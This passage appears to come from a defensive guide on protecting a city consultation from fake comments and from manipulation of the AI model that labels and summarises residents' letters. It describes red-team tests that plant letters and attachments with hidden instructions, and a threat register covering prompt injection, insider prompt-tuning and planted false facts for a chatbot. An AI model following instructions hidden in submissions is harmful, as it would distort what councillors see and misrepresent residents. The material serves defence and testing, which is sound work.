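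GSA gave no reason for the removal and did not respond to 404 Media's questions. In its email to the organisations, reproduced in *Regulations.gov API* (2025), GSA said that "as of Friday" only approved federal agencies could use the tool. It apologised for the lack of notice and said the organisations' supporters could still comment through the website. Accounts of the date differ because GSA sent the email on Monday, August 11, and 404 Media took "Friday" to mean the end of that week. Skerry and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program give August 8, which fits better with the apology.

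The groups objected mainly to the extra work for their supporters. Someone who had been able to write in one box and click a button now had to find the right docket, fill in the government's form and pass the reCAPTCHA test. Fight for the Future's chief technology officer compared this to giving people instructions for their tax return. The Center for Reproductive Rights (2025) was urging people to comment on a Department of Veterans Affairs rule on reproductive health services, and complained that the tool disappeared halfway through the comment period. More than 120 groups asked GSA to restore the tool, according to Skerry.

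Some of the groups also accused the administration of trying to silence its critics, but no published record establishes the motive. The Center for Reproductive Rights requested GSA's internal messages and asked whether businesses and trade associations had kept access. The Center's *GSA FOIA* lists that request as under administrative appeal.

Removing the tool probably did more harm than good as a control against fabrication. GSA could identify who filed through it, but the form that stayed open lets anyone type any name. The tool had its own weakness, since GSA verified the organisation and not the people it claimed to represent. In 2017, the broadband group could have signed the same certificate in good faith while its contractors made up the comments.

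Nobody has measured how many comments the removal prevented. Very large dockets are still possible. The grants rule and a Census Bureau proposal on whom to count as a resident have each passed 100,000 comments since then, according to Marcum and Paine, but both attracted unusual attention. The loss may be greater for obscure rules, where fewer people will search for the docket on their own. If the city ever has to close a route, it should explain why, give notice and, unless an attack is under way, wait until open consultations have finished.

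### Limiting what a submission can do

The city could set its own rate limit, for example ten responses an hour from one internet connection. This would slow a crude program and give staff time to notice it, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who is patient or pays for many connections. The form should put responses over the limit in a queue for staff instead of rejecting them, because many will come from residents sharing a connection at a library or hostel.

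Counting distinct arguments protects more of what the councillors need. Staff group the letters that make the same point, list the point once and put the best evidence for it underneath. Software can do part of this, and GSA already gives federal agencies a tool for detecting near-duplicate comments. The point about the dialysis clinic goes on the list no matter how many people make it, so an attacker can't push it out by sending 600 letters about something else, as they could when a theme needed 2 percent of responses to be included.

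Respondents lose some influence under this method. Someone who signs a campaign letter adds nothing to a list of arguments, even if the charge would take a tenth of her income. The Brennan Center notes that regulators tend to discount comments about values and preferences in favour of detailed technical ones, often from industry, which skews policy towards groups that can afford the expertise. The city should therefore publish the totals alongside the list, with a note that the totals describe only the people who chose to respond.

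An attacker can also adapt by inventing arguments. If 500 fabricated letters each raise a different objection, staff could first ask whether each objection, if true, would require a change to the scheme. That might leave 60 to investigate. At half an hour each, investigating them would take 30 hours, compared with 250 for all 500.

The city can limit the model in a similar way by having it label letters one at a time and using ordinary software to count the labels. The city should also make sure the model can't change the database. These limits don't burden respondents, and they work even when a detector misses an injection.

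### Making distortion visible

A randomly selected panel is hard to infiltrate because nobody can volunteer for it. The city would draw addresses at random and write to each one, inviting the adult whose birthday comes next. The Brennan Center considers polls that recruit by address relatively well protected from AI manipulation, although it made that judgment around 2023. If 600 people answer, the margin of error is about four percentage points, or more if some kinds of people are less likely to reply.

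A gap between the panel and the consultation can have causes other than fraud. If the dashboard shows 54 percent in favour and the panel 38 percent, 3,000 responses may have been fabricated, or cyclists may have been keener to respond than drivers. The city can't find out which by asking panel members whether they also took part in the consultation, because in a city of 400,000 adults only about 15 of the 600 members would have done so. The gap is a reason to look harder at who sent the letters, and for councillors not to read the dashboard as a poll. The panel's main drawback for participation is that most residents can't join it, so it can't replace the open form.

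Having an official read a sample of letters places no burden on respondents except some loss of privacy. The official reads 400 letters chosen at random and labels each one before seeing the model's label. At two minutes a letter, this takes a little over 13 hours. If the two labels differ on eight letters, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 1 and 4 percent.

A sample of that size has only a 4 percent chance of including an argument that appears in a single letter. The official should therefore read another 200 letters that were hard for the model to assign to any theme. These are the most likely to include unusual English or a new objection, and reading them adds less than seven hours.

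Publishing the data lets outsiders repeat the count. Marcum and Paine used data on 62,432 rulemaking dockets and 19.77 million comments from two free collections, Spicy Regs and Mirrulations, which copy material from Regulations.gov. Copies held elsewhere also help when records disappear. *Comments on OMB research rule mysteriously removed from federal website* (Rutgers Bloustein School, 2026) reports that this happened to some comments on the grants rule. Someone with an earlier copy can identify the missing comments, but can't tell from it whether the agency had a good reason for removing them, such as protecting a patient's medical details.

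Publishing comments can discourage people from responding. The city could start with GSA's rules on personal details, under which the text of a posted comment and the date it arrived are always public, each agency decides whether to show names and postcodes, and street addresses, emails and telephone numbers are never public. Even with the name removed, a letter about one person's dialysis appointments and the street she lives on could identify her. The city could let people mark a passage as private, then publish a short description in its place.

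The city should publish the labels, the prompt and the model version at the same time, after the consultation closes, so that attackers can't use them to adjust their letters. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic and the labels. They still couldn't check who wrote the letters, so its auditor would need access to the contact details.

### Testing the controls before the consultation opens

The city can measure how much distortion its controls let through by attacking a copy of its own system. The test requires letters with known correct labels, so staff take 1,000 from an earlier transport consultation, remove personal details and label them by hand, which takes about 33 hours. In this example, 400 letters favour the proposal and 600 oppose it, and 21 of the 1,000 mention access to a clinic.

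Testers then add synthetic letters to the copy. They record each letter's number in a separate list that the model can't read, because a marker in the text might affect how the model treats the letter. The copy must have no connection to the live dashboard or the archive. Otherwise the test letters could end up in the published totals or the chatbot's training data.

Before planting anything, the testers run the system several times on the genuine letters alone. Models can give different answers to the same input, so the testers need to know how much the results vary without an attack. They also write down the failure limits before planting anything, because people who set them after seeing the results will be tempted to choose limits the system has already met.

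| What the testers plant | What they measure | Result that fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 20 and 200 varied letters in favour | The total, and the labels on genuine letters | More than five genuine labels change beyond normal variation |
| One file with a hidden instruction, then ten | The position and contents of the summary | A change that ordinary letters on the same side don't cause |
| 60 letters that don't mention the clinic | Whether the summary mentions the clinic | The clinic is missing from any run |
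| 80 copies of an honest campaign letter | How many the filter deletes or flags | Any automatic deletion |
| Prompt changes by an official told to slant the summary | The log of runs | Any run missing from the log |

If the system counts every planted letter and makes no other mistakes, 2 letters raise support from 40 percent to 40.1, 20 raise it to 41.2 and 200 raise it to 50. If 20 letters instead raise it to 44 percent, nearly three points must come from changed labels on genuine letters. That points to injection or a labelling fault, which a better duplicate filter wouldn't fix.

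Comparing the results with those for ordinary letters in the second test separates the effect of an instruction from the effect of one more supporter, which the experiments on consensus statements didn't do. In the clinic test, even if all of 20 summaries mention the clinic, up to 15 percent of future ones could still omit it, by the rule of three. Sixty runs without an omission would lower that limit to 5 percent.

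A fixed set of attacks shows only how the system handles those attacks, so the city should also give somebody outside the project two days to keep rewriting letters until an attack succeeds. After any change to the prompt, the filter or the model, the testers should repeat the whole set, including the honest campaign letters, because a fix for one attack may harm genuine respondents. If the system still fails the tests when the consultation is due to open, the city can delay, have staff write the summary by hand, or open without publishing a total.

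### When the city finds an attack after the vote

Suppose the dashboard shows 54 percent in favour, the councillors approve the charge, and a month later a reporter discovers that many of the letters were false. Staff should first preserve the evidence by freezing the database and saving the logs, the prompt and the original files. If the supplier is about to retire the model, staff should repeat the original run before it does.

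Staff next work out how much the attack changed the results. If they are confident that 2,500 of the 13,000 responses were fabricated, they should remove them, which lowers support to 42.9 percent. They should also publish the figure with all doubtful responses removed, so that the result doesn't depend on one official's judgment about each letter. If the attack affected the summary, they should generate it again without the suspect files and compare the arguments in the two versions.

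The councillors then need to know whether the distortion affected their reasons. A councillor who voted for the charge because "most residents want it" relied on a false figure, but one who relied on an air-quality study didn't. The city should reopen the decision if the corrected result removes a reason that councillors gave for it, or restores an argument they never saw. An attack alone shouldn't cancel a decision, because anyone who expected to lose could then plant clumsy forgeries and expose them after the vote.

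People whose names the attacker used should hear from the city before they read about it in the press, and they need a simple way to disown a letter. The city should make the same corrections to the chatbot's training data as to the published totals. Staff may also have to handle a large number of document requests afterwards. The Brennan Center describes how activists overwhelmed US election offices with such requests, and state laws typically don't let officials refuse a request just because a bot mass-produced it.

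### What US law lets agencies disregard

A federal agency can disregard the number of comments and any comment that is irrelevant to the rule, but it can't necessarily delete every comment its software flags as fake. The Brennan Center thinks only a highly accurate screening tool would be likely to satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act.

The Brennan Center also wants legislators to explicitly authorize agencies to disregard submissions shown to have been sent fraudulently by bots or other automated systems. This would save work, but the wording should still let agencies act on a real error that a fabricated comment points out.

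After a rule becomes final, the presence of fake comments isn't normally enough to overturn it. The Act requires courts to take account of whether an error caused harm, so a challenger has a stronger case if they can show that the agency relied on the false comments or missed a genuine objection among them. An agency that cited public support as a reason for the rule is more vulnerable to a challenge than one that relied on technical evidence. If the agency decides to change the rule, it will usually have to take comments again. Anyone can also petition the agency to amend or repeal the rule.

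The Act doesn't apply to cities, so this city would depend on state and local law. State legislators drafting bills on fake comments need to choose their target carefully, because a ban on AI-written comments would catch residents who use a chatbot honestly. Banning people from filing under someone's name without consent would avoid this, and would have covered the lead generators of 2017.

The main federal guidance is still the 2021 ACUS recommendation on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. ACUS is collecting evidence for a new project on comment processing. On October 26, 2026, it asked people who have commented on federal rules to describe their experience by December 28, according to National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input* (2026). The request mentions "algorithmic tools" but not AI specifically.

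The project still covers AI, as well as agencies' use of contractors. According to Notice & Comment, its consultants will share at most $25,000, which may not pay for much original testing. Any recommendations will be non-binding, but the National Law Review expects agencies to follow them.

### The city's threat register

A threat register records what the city has decided about each threat, including the risk it has chosen to accept. This one covers the consultation and the later chatbot.

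| Threat | Route | Likely effect | Detection | Control | Remaining risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 fabricated responses | Comment form | Support rises from 40% to 50% | Duplicate search, bounced emails, survey of named senders | Email confirmation; separate total for confirmed addresses | Medium: varied letters from working mailboxes | Consultation manager |
| Instruction hidden in a file | Attachment | Wrong label or slanted summary | Compare extracted words with visible words | Label letters singly; count with ordinary software | Medium: false facts contain no instruction | Head of IT security |
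| Insider tries prompts until one suits | Prompt, model or theme list | An objection disappears | Log of every run; second model run by an outsider | Fix the prompt before opening; two people approve changes | High: bias in the original prompt | City auditor |
| Letters that crowd out an argument | Comment form | The clinic drops out of the summary | Read letters that fit no theme | List arguments without a minimum count | Low: a reader may miss one letter | Head of transport policy |
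| Fake votes | Voting screen | A statement looks like common ground | Repeat the grouping after voting closes | Publish votes by group; don't treat them as a decision | Medium: small groups are easy to move | Voting platform manager |
| False claims planted for the chatbot | Archive | Drivers get wrong advice and fines | 50 test questions before each launch | Take facts only from the official scheme | Low: the scheme may change before the chatbot does | Head of customer services |

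The ratings are judgments, so the city should attach the test results and other evidence that support them. The fabricated responses, for instance, are a medium risk only if councillors treat the total as one piece of evidence. If councillors have promised to follow the majority, the same attack could decide the policy and the rating should be high.

Each risk's owner needs the power to act on it. The auditor can own the insider threat, having the power to demand the logs and report directly to the councillors. The consultation manager may be the insider, or report to the person who is, so she can't own that risk. A councillor or senior official should sign off the remaining risks, because the people who built the system have a reason to understate them.

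### Signs of a poor threat model

If a register lists no insiders, the people who wrote it usually considered only threats from outside. The city can check for this by asking who could change the summary without submitting a response. If any of them are missing from the register, the threat model is incomplete.

Another bad sign is a detector with a catch rate but no estimate of false positives. If a supplier says only that its detector finds 90 percent of fake letters, the city can't tell how many residents' genuine letters it would wrongly exclude. A supplier who can't estimate false positives probably hasn't tested the detector on enough genuine letters. The estimate should include separate figures for supporters, opponents and people writing in a second language.

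Some threat models describe every attack on the software but leave out the decisions that depend on its outputs. Unless each output is linked to a decision, nobody can tell whether a two-point error matters. It might be harmless in a list of themes but decisive if councillors have agreed to drop the charge when support falls below 40 percent. The register should record who uses each figure and what they will do with it.

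A threat model also needs a date for its next review. The city should review its threat model when the consultation closes, before it trains the chatbot, and whenever the supplier changes the AI model or the council changes how it will use the result. If the supplier replaces the AI model halfway through the consultation, the earlier test results no longer apply to the system reading the letters.
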